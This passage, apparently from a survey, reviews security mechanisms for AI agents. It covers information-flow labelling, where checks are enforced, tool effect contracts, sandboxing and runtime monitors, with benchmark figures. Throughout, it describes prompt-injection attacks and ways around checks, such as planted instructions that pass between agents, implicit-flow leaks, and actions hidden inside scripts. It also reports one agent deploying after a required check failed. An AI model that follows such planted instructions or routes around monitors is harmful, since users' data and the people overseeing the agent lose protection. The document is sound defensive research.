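*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GAAP. It labels data with the names of individual items, such as "passport number" or a file path, and each permission determines whether one item may go to one recipient. GAAP also logs every disclosure. When the airline returns the confirmation, GAAP looks up what the airline already has, attaches those labels to the confirmation and checks whether the friend may receive the passport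 number. GAAP could likewise have checked whether the formatting service may receive data from the annex before the office assistant uploaded table 3.

GAAP relies on a short description of each tool to avoid giving every output the labels of every input. The description states who receives the tool's inputs and which of those inputs the tool might return. An airline's tool, for example, might return a name but never a password. If a description is wrong, labels go missing, so Stanley and colleagues want the public to be able to inspect the descriptions.

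GAAP treats both the model and the user's prompt as untrusted, and it counts even the company that runs the model as a recipient of data. Users therefore have to keep private data out of their prompts and refer to it by name. GAAP guarantees only confidentiality, so a planted instruction could still make the agent delete a file.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none made GAAP disclose data without permission. Conseca and a language model acting as a judge each let five of the seven attacks succeed on some tasks. GAAP completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 10% fewer on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require unexpected steps. In both of these tests, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure. AgentDyn's developers report that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks.

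Remembering permissions reduced GAAP's questions to the user from 3.8 to 1.5 per task over 100 similar tasks. Conseca averaged only 0.2, but that was because it often classified disclosures as safe without user input. Tasks took 188 seconds on average with GAAP, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and model use cost 2.9 times as much.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

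Labels can also disappear when work passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the applicants' details, had them summarized and passed the summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

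The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their original plans, because their planning models never received the planted text. But the coordinating agent put the summary into the request it sent to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and added the email. The same thing could happen in the office task if the assistant pasted its draft into a message asking a second agent to review it.

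Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for trusted instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and another for labeled data, which the planning model can refer to but not see.

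On a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures differ little because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the boundary between agents. The job-applicant case is stronger evidence that CaMeL on each agent leaves this boundary exposed. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

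### Copying a secret and acting on it

Labels work best when data moves visibly from one place to another. If the assistant pastes a salary into an email, the email takes the salary's label. The assistant might also read the salary table and cancel Bob's meeting if the total exceeds the budget. The cancellation contains no salary data, but Bob can learn something about the total from it. Researchers call the pasted salary an explicit flow and the cancellation an implicit flow.

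Fides guarantees only that explicit flows obey the policy, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something secret. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because full protection would in practice forbid nearly every public action once the agent had read anything secret.

CaMeL is designed to track implicit flows too, but Garby and colleagues found a case it misses. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a public variable, *rich*, to true, changes it to false if the user's bank balance is below a threshold, and then sends an email if *rich* is still true. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, *rich* keeps its public label, and the email reveals that the balance is not below the threshold. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its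 labels don't cover, so an attacker could in principle repeat the attack to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

One remedy is to examine both branches, including the one the program doesn't take. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, which Dorothy and Peter Denning published in 1977, showed how to do this by analysing a program before it runs. GAAP does something similar with an agent's plan. If a decision depends on private data, every step on either branch carries that data's label until the branches meet again. Cancelling Bob's meeting would then require permission to disclose salary data to Bob.

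Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language that stops a program from changing a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. They proved that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, meaning that secret inputs do not affect public results. The proof is machine-checked and also covers agents that write and run their own code.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the theorem concerns probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let μ₀(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) be the probabilities that they finish with public result *q*. The theorem states that there is a function ω such that

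μ₀(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*, with Σω(*q*) ≤ 1.

If both runs always finish, each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so both must equal ω and the secret makes no difference. If a check sometimes stops a run, the secret may affect whether it finishes. The two distributions then differ by at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing. For example, if the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, the distributions differ by at most 3 percentage points. An observer who sees only one run cannot confirm the property, because it compares two runs.

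The theorem assumes that developers have labelled every source of data correctly and placed checks on every sensitive tool. It also treats all tools and data as part of the program, but real online services are outside it. Endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted data, although a version of the theorem shows that endorsement cannot expose secrets.

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on, but the agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file, as the task required, so the label checks allowed the payment. Removing endorsement blocks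 this attack but reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

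## Where checks are placed and what each place can see

CaMeL, Fides and LLMbda all depend on a check that can stop a call before it takes effect. The place where the check runs is the enforcement point, and an email from the office assistant passes through several possible enforcement points. The model proposes the message, the host runs the mail tool, a gateway may forward the request, the operating system opens a connection, and the mail service delivers the message.

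Surapani and colleagues describe a tradeoff among these places. A check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it usually has less information about the task and the reason for a request.

### Six places to stop a request

This table adds browser traffic to the places they compare:

| Place | What it observes | What it can stop | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
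| Beside the model | the proposed tool and arguments, sometimes the task | a call before anything runs | calls that don't pass through the host |
| Around the tool | the final arguments | a forbidden recipient or amount | hidden effects inside the tool |
| Protocol gateway | the server, the tool and the token | calls outside the token's scope | the user's task and the text behind the call |
| Browser's network requests | each request to a website | a purchase or deletion, whatever the agent clicked | misuse of permitted requests |
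| Operating system | files, programs and connections | access to an unlisted file or host | the meaning of a permitted connection |
| The service itself | the credential and the resource | any request the credential does not cover | the user's task, unless the request carries it |

A guard beside the model may examine only one proposed call. A guard built into the host can also use the user's request, earlier results and handoffs to sub-agents, but it works only within that host's framework.

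The Open Agent Passport is an example of a check around the tool. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes it as a hook that holds each call until an ordinary program has compared the call with a signed list of the agent's capabilities and limits, such as a maximum payment. If the list has expired or no policy covers the call, the hook refuses it. The median delay was 53 milliseconds over 1,000 measurements.

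Uchibeke also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could manipulate an agent into unauthorized actions. Participants succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The hook evidently enforced the restrictive policy, although a policy can also stop every attempt by allowing very little. Uchibeke works for APort, the company behind the system. The hook does not protect against an attacker who controls the host, or prevent harmful actions within the agent's limits.

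A check at a protocol gateway depends mainly on the token. Surapani and colleagues point out that MCP's authorization rules do not represent the task or limit a call's arguments.

The service makes the final decision about access to its own resources, but it may lack information about whom an agent is working for. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform for running agents in Amazon's cloud, every call goes through Amazon's permission system. The call identifies the agent's role but not the person who set the task.

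### One message, several outcomes

Surapani and colleagues use a calendar assistant to show why it matters where a check is placed. A user asks the assistant to summarize the week's meetings, which requires permission only to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

In the full design, the host labels the invitations as untrusted when they arrive. If the assistant tries to read the salary from the personnel system, the host refuses, because that system is outside the grant and the request came from untrusted text. If the assistant tries to email the outside address, the host refuses because the user never granted permission to send anything. Neither refusal depends on recognising the invitation as an attack. The user can review a record of the decision and confirm the refusal, approve the action once or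 narrow it.

With only one check in place, the outcome for the email depends on where that check sits:

| Position of the check | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| Beside the model, without labels | The guard can block it, but has no evidence that the invitation prompted it. A sub-agent's call may bypass the guard. |
| Around the mail tool | A rule allowing only internal recipients blocks it, along with any outside message the user did request. |
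| At a gateway to the mail service | The token is valid, so the gateway must either refuse all outside messages or allow this one. |
| In the host, with labels and the grant | The host blocks it because the user did not authorize it and untrusted text prompted it. |
| At the mail service | The service can refuse it even if the call avoided the host, provided that the credential excludes it. |

Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single position has both a full view of the workflow and control of the boundary, so they recommend several layers of checks. Their trace is a worked illustration that they did not run as an experiment.

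The trace also suggests that a check's position matters less when the request carries the user's grant. A check around the mail tool could refuse this email without any information about the invitation, as long as the request showed that the user had granted only calendar access. The labels are essential when the user has authorized a message. If the user asks the assistant to send the summary to an outside colleague, a check on the recipient will allow the email even if the assistant has added the salary.

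### How the restriction to Alice gets lost

The grant often fails to reach the later checks because each component describes permissions in its own way. In the office task, a policy may correctly limit the grant to Alice and the summary, but the system then issues a general credential for sending mail that includes neither restriction.

To prevent this, either the service has to receive and enforce the restrictions, or another component has to enforce them before the request reaches the service. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

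α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

Here *P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. ℰ(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects those controls allow, α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. In words, the policy must permit every effect the controls allow.

With only the general mail credential, the allowed effects include sending a message to Bob's address. The function α maps this to "disclose this text to Bob", which is not in ⟦*P*⟧, so the implementation fails the condition even if the assistant never writes to Bob.

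An attenuated token that only permits sending the summary to Alice could solve the problem if the mail service supported it. Otherwise, the host could keep the general credential and check each message's recipient and content against the grant before using the credential to send it. This works only if nothing else can use that credential.

The condition does not require an implementation to allow everything the policy permits. A system that blocks every message would satisfy it, so developers also have to measure how much legitimate work the system allows.

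A program can check the condition automatically if the policy and the descriptions of effects use a logic restricted enough that the program can always reach an answer. The translation α must also include every effect a call might have. If Alice's address were a mailing list, for example, α would have to count all its members as recipients. The system must also block routes around the checks. For rules about order or running totals, the same condition applies to whole histories of effects.

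### Describing what a tool does

To translate calls into effects, a system needs accurate information about each tool. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, explicit descriptions of what a tool can read, what it can send and to whom, and what it can change. In the office task, three contracts might look like this:

| | Local formatter | Hosted formatter | Mail tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | the table it receives | the table it receives | the message and attachments |
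| Sends | nothing | the table, to the hosting company | the message, to every recipient |
| Changes | the draft | the draft | the sent-mail folder |

The two formatters could have identical interfaces, each taking a table and returning a tidier one. Only the contract shows that one of them discloses the salaries. The system may block permitted work if a contract lists effects the tool can't have, and it may allow unauthorized effects if the contract omits real ones.

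*AC4A* already relies on a partial contract, in which each application supplies a function that takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. If an agent asks for calendar events from 1 January to 15 February, the function might return permissions for those 46 days or, less precisely, for both months. AC4A allows the call only if the user's grants cover all of these permissions.

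AC4A cannot verify the list. If the function mistakenly lists only January for a call that also reads February, an agent with permission for January can read February's events too. *Agenra* also depends on accurate declarations. Its checking program comes with machine-checked proofs, but those proofs assume that tools perform only their declared effects.

On web pages, AC4A uses a file that links parts of the page to permissions, and hides the parts an agent may not access. Parts missing from the file stay visible. This keeps the file manageable, since a page may contain thousands of elements, but departs from the principle of denying access by default.

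In one case study, AC4A protected the history of a player's tic-tac-toe games. It refused to list past games until the user granted permission to read them, and it still refused to delete them afterwards. Another involved booking a flight with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. These examples show how the mechanism works, but not how often developers would write incorrect mappings.

### When a tool changes behind the same interface

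A correct contract can go out of date. If the local formatter starts sending tables to an outside company but keeps the same name, arguments and results, a check based on the old contract still allows the call. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the tool's identity, version, source and a fingerprint of its definition, and reviewing the policy whenever any of these changes.

In ETDI, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, tool providers sign versioned definitions that include the permissions each tool requires. A host can then detect when a definition has changed or comes from someone other than the provider, and ask the user for approval again. This helps against what *AgentBound* calls a rug pull, in which a server behaves well until users trust it and then changes a tool's description.

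A signature shows who published a definition, but it can't show that the tool behaves as described. If the provider changes the code but not the definition, the signature remains valid. With a remote server, the provider can do this without sending anything new to the user's computer. ETDI also relies on the services to enforce the permissions a definition declares.

AgentBound can enforce such limits on servers that run locally. Each MCP server gets a manifest, modelled on Android's app permissions, that lists the resources it needs, such as files, network access or secrets. A sandbox prevents the server from using anything else, with no changes to the server itself. For example, a mapping server that is allowed to contact only its map provider cannot send data to another address, even if somebody has changed its code.

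AgentBound's developers collected 296 popular MCP servers and generated manifests from their source code. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers for review, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. Those who didn't reply might have found more errors. In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

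A manifest generated from code describes what the server does, which may be more than it should do, so someone has to review the manifest before the sandbox can provide least privilege. The sandbox also can't check how a server uses its access. For example, a mail server allowed to contact its mail provider could still send the summary to Bob.

Similar questions arise with skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that limit them. SkillGuard checks each capability a skill tries to use against the skill's manifest and the permissions granted for the session. This could prevent a report-writing skill from sending email if its manifest does not mention email.

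SkillScope instead examines a skill's instructions and code for actions that may need too much permission. It replays tasks to test whether those actions are necessary, then modifies the skill to restrict the ones that are not. Whether it restricts the right actions therefore depends on how well the replayed tasks represent later ones, while SkillGuard can check each use as it happens.

### Checking web requests instead of clicks

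An agent that controls a browser acts by moving the pointer, clicking and typing, and may have no tool called "send email" or "place order". The same click can open a message on one page and delete one on another, so rules about clicks are hard to write. An agent can also often reach the same page by several routes.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) places the check on the requests that the browser sends to websites. Each website would publish an *agent sitemap*, a kind of effect contract in which its developers list the site's security-relevant requests and what they do. An Amazon sitemap, for example, might identify one request as viewing the cart and another as placing an order.

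The developers, or another trusted party, also write a set of policies for these actions. When a user sets a task, a language model uses only the user's prompt and the policy descriptions to select the smallest set of policies that would allow the task. The user reviews the selection, and a browser extension enforces it. For example, if the user allows one purchase of up to $50, the extension can check the total on the checkout page against that limit and count completed orders, so the agent can't place two orders for $49 each.

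Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Each of three models chose the correct policies at least 94% of the time in every category. They were less reliable on 32 shopping tasks that also required them to fill in details such as price limits, where they selected the right policies and filled in every value 81–97% of the time. This makes the user's review important.

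To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that imitated an agent fully controlled by an attacker on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The policies allowed only reading and writing issues. The extension blocked all 12 attacks, which each required a forbidden action such as deleting a project. The test did not cover misuse of permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to comment on an issue could still post something harmful.

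A sequence of 11 page navigations took 13.93 seconds without the extension and 14.94–16.02 seconds with it, depending on the size of the sitemap. An agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model. The larger obstacle is that websites would have to publish and maintain accurate sitemaps, because the extension adds no protection where an entry is missing or wrong. It also does not cover WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates, or track whether private data has entered a request.

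AC4A and ceLLMate could complement each other. AC4A can keep an agent from reading part of a page, while ceLLMate can stop a forbidden request regardless of how the agent produced it.

### Checking the object instead of its name

Operating-system checks can go wrong because the name in a request may not identify what the request will affect. For example, a file name can be a link to another file, so a check that approves the name may allow access to a file nobody meant to approve. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) proposes object-bound confinement, in which the system first finds the actual file or other object, then decides whether to allow access to it, and finally verifies that the operation uses the same object.

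Commey's prototype for coding agents, ZTAC, runs the agent in a sandbox. The agent has to go through a trusted program called a broker to read or change the user's files, run a program or use the network. If an action needs approval, the broker shows the person the actual object rather than the name the agent gave. The approval works once, expires after ten minutes and becomes invalid if the object changes. This prevents an agent from using approval for one file on another.

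The broker also turns its file rules into a sandbox for every program it starts. This translation could also lose a restriction, so Commey compared the two sets of rules on 52 cases. Every result was as expected, including three cases where the two sets differed because the sandbox is intentionally stricter.

Commey then ran 74 scripted attacks and a set of ordinary programming work under five levels of protection:

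| Protection | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools and a sandbox for commands | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker, with the agent itself unconfined | 12 | 43 | 4 |
| Broker, with the agent confined | 2 | 43 | 4 |

The last two configurations use the same broker and rules. Confining the agent stopped ten more attacks, all of which acted on the computer directly without going through the broker. A well-designed check therefore provides complete mediation only if the system also blocks routes around it.

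ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a person to review. Those 14 are stopped only if the reviewer refuses them, and reviewers often approve harmful requests. The two attacks that succeeded sent a secret to a service the policy allowed. Preventing them would require tracking the data, or ensuring that no agent has both access to the secret and a way to send it out.

Commey measured a delay of 4.0 milliseconds for a request that did no work, and 8.5–18.4 milliseconds for starting a program. The lost functionality is a bigger problem than the delay, because three of the seven workflows failed. They failed because ZTAC does not let programs start other programs, protects certain files that developers' tools use, and does not support one common way of saving changes.

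The attack results probably overstate how well ZTAC would do against new attacks, because Commey designed both the system and the tests. Building the tests and reviewing the code exposed eight flaws in the prototype, seven of which involved confusing a name with the object it refers to. Commey fixed all eight before the final evaluation. The tests used one small project on a Mac and scripted requests instead of a real agent.

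Some effects also occur after the agent has finished. If the agent edits a file that controls how a program is built, the developer's own tools may run the new instructions later, outside the sandbox. ZTAC can require approval for changes to files known to carry this risk, but it can't list every such file. Commey concludes that a person needs to review the content of some changes.

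## Runtime monitors that judge a history of actions

The two attacks that got past ZTAC combined two permitted actions, reading a secret and contacting an approved service. A monitor that keeps a history of the run can refuse the second action because of the first.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the standard account of what such monitors can do. An execution monitor watches the steps of a running program and terminates the program if its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and the security parts of operating systems work this way. The monitor has information only about the steps taken so far, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

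This limits the policies it can enforce. Let *ok*(σ) mean that the policy accepts the run σ. An enforceable policy has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run separately, so a program complies exactly when *ok*(σ) holds for every run σ.
- Nothing can repair a violation. If *ok*(τ) is false, then *ok*(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If *ok*(σ) is false, then *ok* is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some *i*.

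The second condition is needed because a run can end at any moment. If a monitor lets a bad run continue so that a later step can correct it, the run may end before that step occurs.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, which require that some specific bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property, where the bad thing is a forbidden request. Basin et al. (2012) also place history-based access control in this class. "Nobody waits more than an hour for a file" is a safety property because a violation can be detected as soon as a wait exceeds an hour, but "nobody waits forever for a file" is not, because any wait so far might still end.

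Stopping the program may not be enough to enforce even a safety property. For example, if the office assistant must deliver the summary by 17:00, stopping it at 17:00 doesn't get the summary delivered.

Rules about information flow fail the first condition, because whether a secret influenced a message depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent such flows enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless runs.

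### A monitor with two states

Schneider's first example of a stricter rule is "no Send after FileRead". He draws it as a security automaton, a state machine that reads the program's steps and rejects any step for which it has no transition.

The office could adapt this to "no outside message after reading confidential records". The automaton starts in a state called *clean*, where it accepts every action. Reading a confidential record moves it to *exposed*, where it accepts every action except a message to somebody outside the office. It has no transition back to *clean*.

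Suppose the approved records are confidential and Alice works in the office:

| Assistant's action | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request a blank template from the hosted formatter | clean | goes ahead |
| Open an approved record | clean | goes ahead, state becomes exposed |
| Send the draft to the reviewer | exposed | goes ahead |
| Upload table 3 to the hosted formatter | exposed | refused |
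| Send the summary to Alice | exposed | goes ahead |

In the table, the monitor blocks only the forbidden step and lets the run continue, because if it ended the run at the upload, the message to Alice would never be reached.

The automaton can stop the salary leak by remembering one fact, but it gets other cases wrong. It would block the upload of a table that contains nothing confidential. It would allow the assistant to send the summary to Bob if Bob also works in the office. If Alice worked elsewhere, it would block the one message the user asked for.

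The office can fix the problem with Bob by adding a second automaton that accepts messages only to Alice and the reviewer. Schneider shows that monitors working together enforce all their policies at once, so a complicated policy can be built from simple ones. Fixing the other two mistakes requires more information about each action.

### What the history has to contain

A list of tool names in the order the agent used them is too little to constrain how an agent combines its permissions. The monitor needs at least ten kinds of information, and leaving out any of them hides a failure:

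| What the monitor records | A failure this makes visible |
|---|---|
| Who asked | A colleague with no access to the records gets the assistant to summarize them |
| The grant in force | The assistant sends the summary after the user has withdrawn permission |
| Arguments of the call | A planted message uses an approval meant for a different reply |
| The resource a name leads to | The name of an approved record is a link to another file |
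| Where the data came from | Table 3 came from the salary annex |
| Actual recipients | Alice's address is a mailing list |
| Total disclosure so far | Several permitted offers of meeting times reveal most of a calendar |
| Money spent | Two orders, each within the limit, exceed it together |
| Delegations | The assistant appoints the agent that approves its draft |
| Actions still pending | The assistant repeats an order that the shop may already have accepted |

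*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two kinds of approval that illustrate the row on arguments. Under *tool approval*, the user approves the next message, whatever it contains, so an injected message can use the approval before the intended one does. Under *call approval*, the user approves only one exact reply.

Names and arguments can also change between the check and the action. *PACE* (2026), a system for enforcing limits on tool calls, freezes the arguments before it checks them. It stores each one as a value or a reference to a specific version of a resource. If it can neither copy a resource nor identify its version, it refuses the call. It also records the origin of each argument separately, since a message's recipient may come from the user and its body from a web page.

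### From single events to paths

The simplest rules respond to one event. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a money transfer, a rule can require the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run some other action, or have a language model reconsider the step.

AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in a set of simulated robot tasks. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot tasks caught only 70.96% of hazards, although 95.56% of their warnings were correct. Writing the right rules is harder than enforcing them, which takes milliseconds.

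A rule about transfers does not need much history. A rule about the salary table does, because the upload is harmful only if the table came from the annex. SEAgent, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe, looks for such connections in a graph. Its nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and its arrows show where information has gone. One of its rules covers this path:

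tool *A* → anything → send_email.

SEAgent blocks the email if *A* returns personal data and has a high sensitivity rating. Under other rules, it can prompt the user or allow the action. Because the path can pass through several agents, SEAgent can also stop an unverified web-search agent from getting a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. But Ji and colleagues tested legitimate tasks on other benchmarks, so these results don't show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the same rules would block. The email rule also doesn't check the recipient. Once the assistant has opened the salary annex, the rule would block a message to Alice as well as one to a stranger, unless the office adds a condition on the address.

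SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each round of work. If it kept the graph, a web search in one round and a request for a private photo in the next would look like an attack. If it cleared only the graph, a planted instruction could remain in the context with no record of its origin. When a later request needs earlier material, a separate component retrieves it and restores its connections in the graph.

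FORGE, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, uses a graph of individual events and writes its policies in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. Its main example reads:

Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*).

FORGE blocks action *a* if it sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and depends on secret data. Two more rules define taint:

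Tainted(*e*) ← UntrustedInput(*e*)

Tainted(*e*) ← DependsOn(*e*, *e*′) ∧ Tainted(*e*′).

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Applying this rule repeatedly traces taint through a chain of any length, for example from a stranger's document to a summary, then to another agent's message, and then to an email. Similar rules trace secrets.

The graph helps when several agents work at once, because FORGE records a connection between two agents' actions only if a message or a tool result could have carried information between them. Timing alone is not enough, even if one agent reads a stranger's document a second before another sends an email.

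Within one context, though, FORGE treats every model output as depending on everything the model was given. Once the assistant has read both a stranger's text and a secret, the rule blocks all its later messages to outsiders, much as labels that only get stricter do. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also tested a policy that checks whether the user requested each effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source.

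They compared this policy with Fides's labels on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results. With the repetition alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding the new policy reduced this to 0.9%, and adding the labels instead reduced it only slightly further, to 0.6%. Agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under the new policy but only 33.2% under the labels.

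FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and its graph accurately describes events and their connections. If code opens a network connection without using a library that FORGE monitors, FORGE neither checks nor records the connection.

### Rules about order

Some rules require an earlier action instead of forbidding one. In the office task, the reviewer must approve the summary before the assistant sends it. The rule has to identify which version the reviewer approved, or the assistant could get approval for one draft and send another.

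Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a monitor for such rules. In its notation, the office could write

prec(send(*x*), approve(*x*)),

meaning that an approval of *x* must precede any sending of *x*. The repeated *x* ties both actions to the same version. VIGIL turns the rule and the recorded run into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether they contradict each other. If they do, it identifies the action responsible.

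Li and colleagues illustrate this with software for a self-driving car. An agent estimates the camera's motion, uses the estimate to find moving objects, and then validates the final result. The policy also requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent never does. Every call looks normal and the final file has the right format, but the car may mistake a pedestrian for part of the background.

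VIGIL can block a call if a required earlier step is missing. If a rule requires a later step, such as "delete the temporary copy afterwards", VIGIL checks the rule only when the run ends, because the agent might still comply until then.

The researchers tested four monitors on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule:

| Monitor | Violations caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
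| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model reading the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The researchers chose this set because its violations depend on the order of actions and on which object an action used. On AgentDojo, where one call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL was barely better than the language model. Tracking history helps most with rules that depend on earlier actions, which matters when a company decides whether to pay for it.

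The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common violations are. Nearly half of the test runs contained a violation. If only 1 run in 100 did, the same error rates would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one.

VIGIL's mistakes came mainly from errors in its formal rules and from actions inside scripts that it could not detect. A language model drafts the rules, and in one case it turned a restriction on *bulk* calendar changes into a restriction on any change, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single meeting. In another case, a script made an archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the policy required a check in between. VIGIL missed this violation because its record showed only that the agent had run the script.

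Li and colleagues also ran 216 tasks using published skills and simulated external tools. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 violations. In one, a skill from Databricks, a data company, required the agent to stop if its command-line program was outdated. The agent's version check failed, but it deployed anyway.

### Sources and remaining uses

A correct order does not guarantee correct arguments. As well as checking where each argument came from, *ToolFence* gives every permission a number of uses and ties it to a stage of the task. Its rule for a payment might be

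send_money: recipient and amount from the user's request, uses = 1.

Before running a call, ToolFence checks the tool, the stage, the sources of the arguments and the number of uses left. It reserves uses atomically and keeps the reservation if a payment's outcome is unknown.

ToolFence tested these conditions on 285 unauthorized calls. A permission that named only the tool let through 89% of them. Adding the source check reduced this to 81%, adding the stage reduced it to 41%, and adding the limit on uses reduced it to under 2%. ToolFence did not refuse any legitimate call. The last two conditions had large effects partly because ToolFence's developers had added test calls that came at the wrong stage or reused an exhausted permission.

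All five remaining failures came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The request was a correct source under ToolFence's rules, and a record of where a value came from cannot show that someone had deceived the user.

Longer attacks were harder to stop. AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, spreads the attacker's instructions over several records, so that the harmful step looks like a normal prerequisite by the time the agent reaches it. With ToolFence, these attacks still succeeded 20–38% of the time on three models. Sometimes the model that reviews requests for new permissions approved one that was too broad.

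A limit on uses can also block the wrong action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes a case in which an injected message uses up the limit, so the monitor correctly enforces it by refusing the user's own reply. This lets the attacker decide which message is sent.

### Combinations as the hard case

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tried to measure how much rules about combinations add. ToolGuardian records what each tool can do, what it did in test runs and what the current task permits, then derives a decision from rules such as

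deny(*T*) ← capability(*T*, shell_exec) ∧ network_access(*T*).

This rule rejects a tool that can both run system commands and use the network. Similar rules cover sequences of tools. For example, ToolGuardian accepts a database tool and a GitHub tool separately, but stops an agent from putting private database records into an update on GitHub.

The runtime test had 12 scenarios with a single call and 8 with several. Ravindran and Deochake wrote the policy as logical rules, as ordinary program code and as instructions for a language model. All three versions made the right decision in all 20 scenarios. When they removed the rules on combinations of calls from the ordinary program, it still got all 12 single-call scenarios right, but it allowed 4 of the 8 combinations that it should have stopped or that belonged to a stopped workflow.

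The researchers conclude that combinations are the hard case at run time. Their test supports this only modestly, since it is small and they designed the scenarios alongside the rules. It does show that better facts about tools are not enough, because the weakened program had the same facts as the full one and lacked only the rules connecting them.

### False blocks and delay

The tests measured the cost to legitimate work in different ways, so these figures can't rank the systems:

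| Monitor | Effect on legitimate work | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, source-based policy | AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | median under 1 millisecond per decision in customer-service tests |
| SEAgent | 2 false alarms on a rewritten set of office tasks | 3–6 milliseconds per policy check |
| VIGIL | flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs | 4.38 seconds per run |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3% with one model | 1.63 times the original running time |

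Checking rules is usually quick. VIGIL's solver takes 0.27 seconds, and most of the remaining time is spent by the language model translating the policy, which a company could do once and store the result. Lost work is a bigger problem than delay, and the amount lost depends mainly on the policy, as FORGE's two results on the same benchmark show.

### When new behavior is normal

Rules can only stop combinations that somebody has described. A monitor could instead learn what an agent normally does and treat departures as suspicious. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares each call with patterns from known legitimate runs and records whether each argument came from the user, a trusted source or an untrusted one. One layer allows familiar values from trusted sources and sends everything else for further checks.

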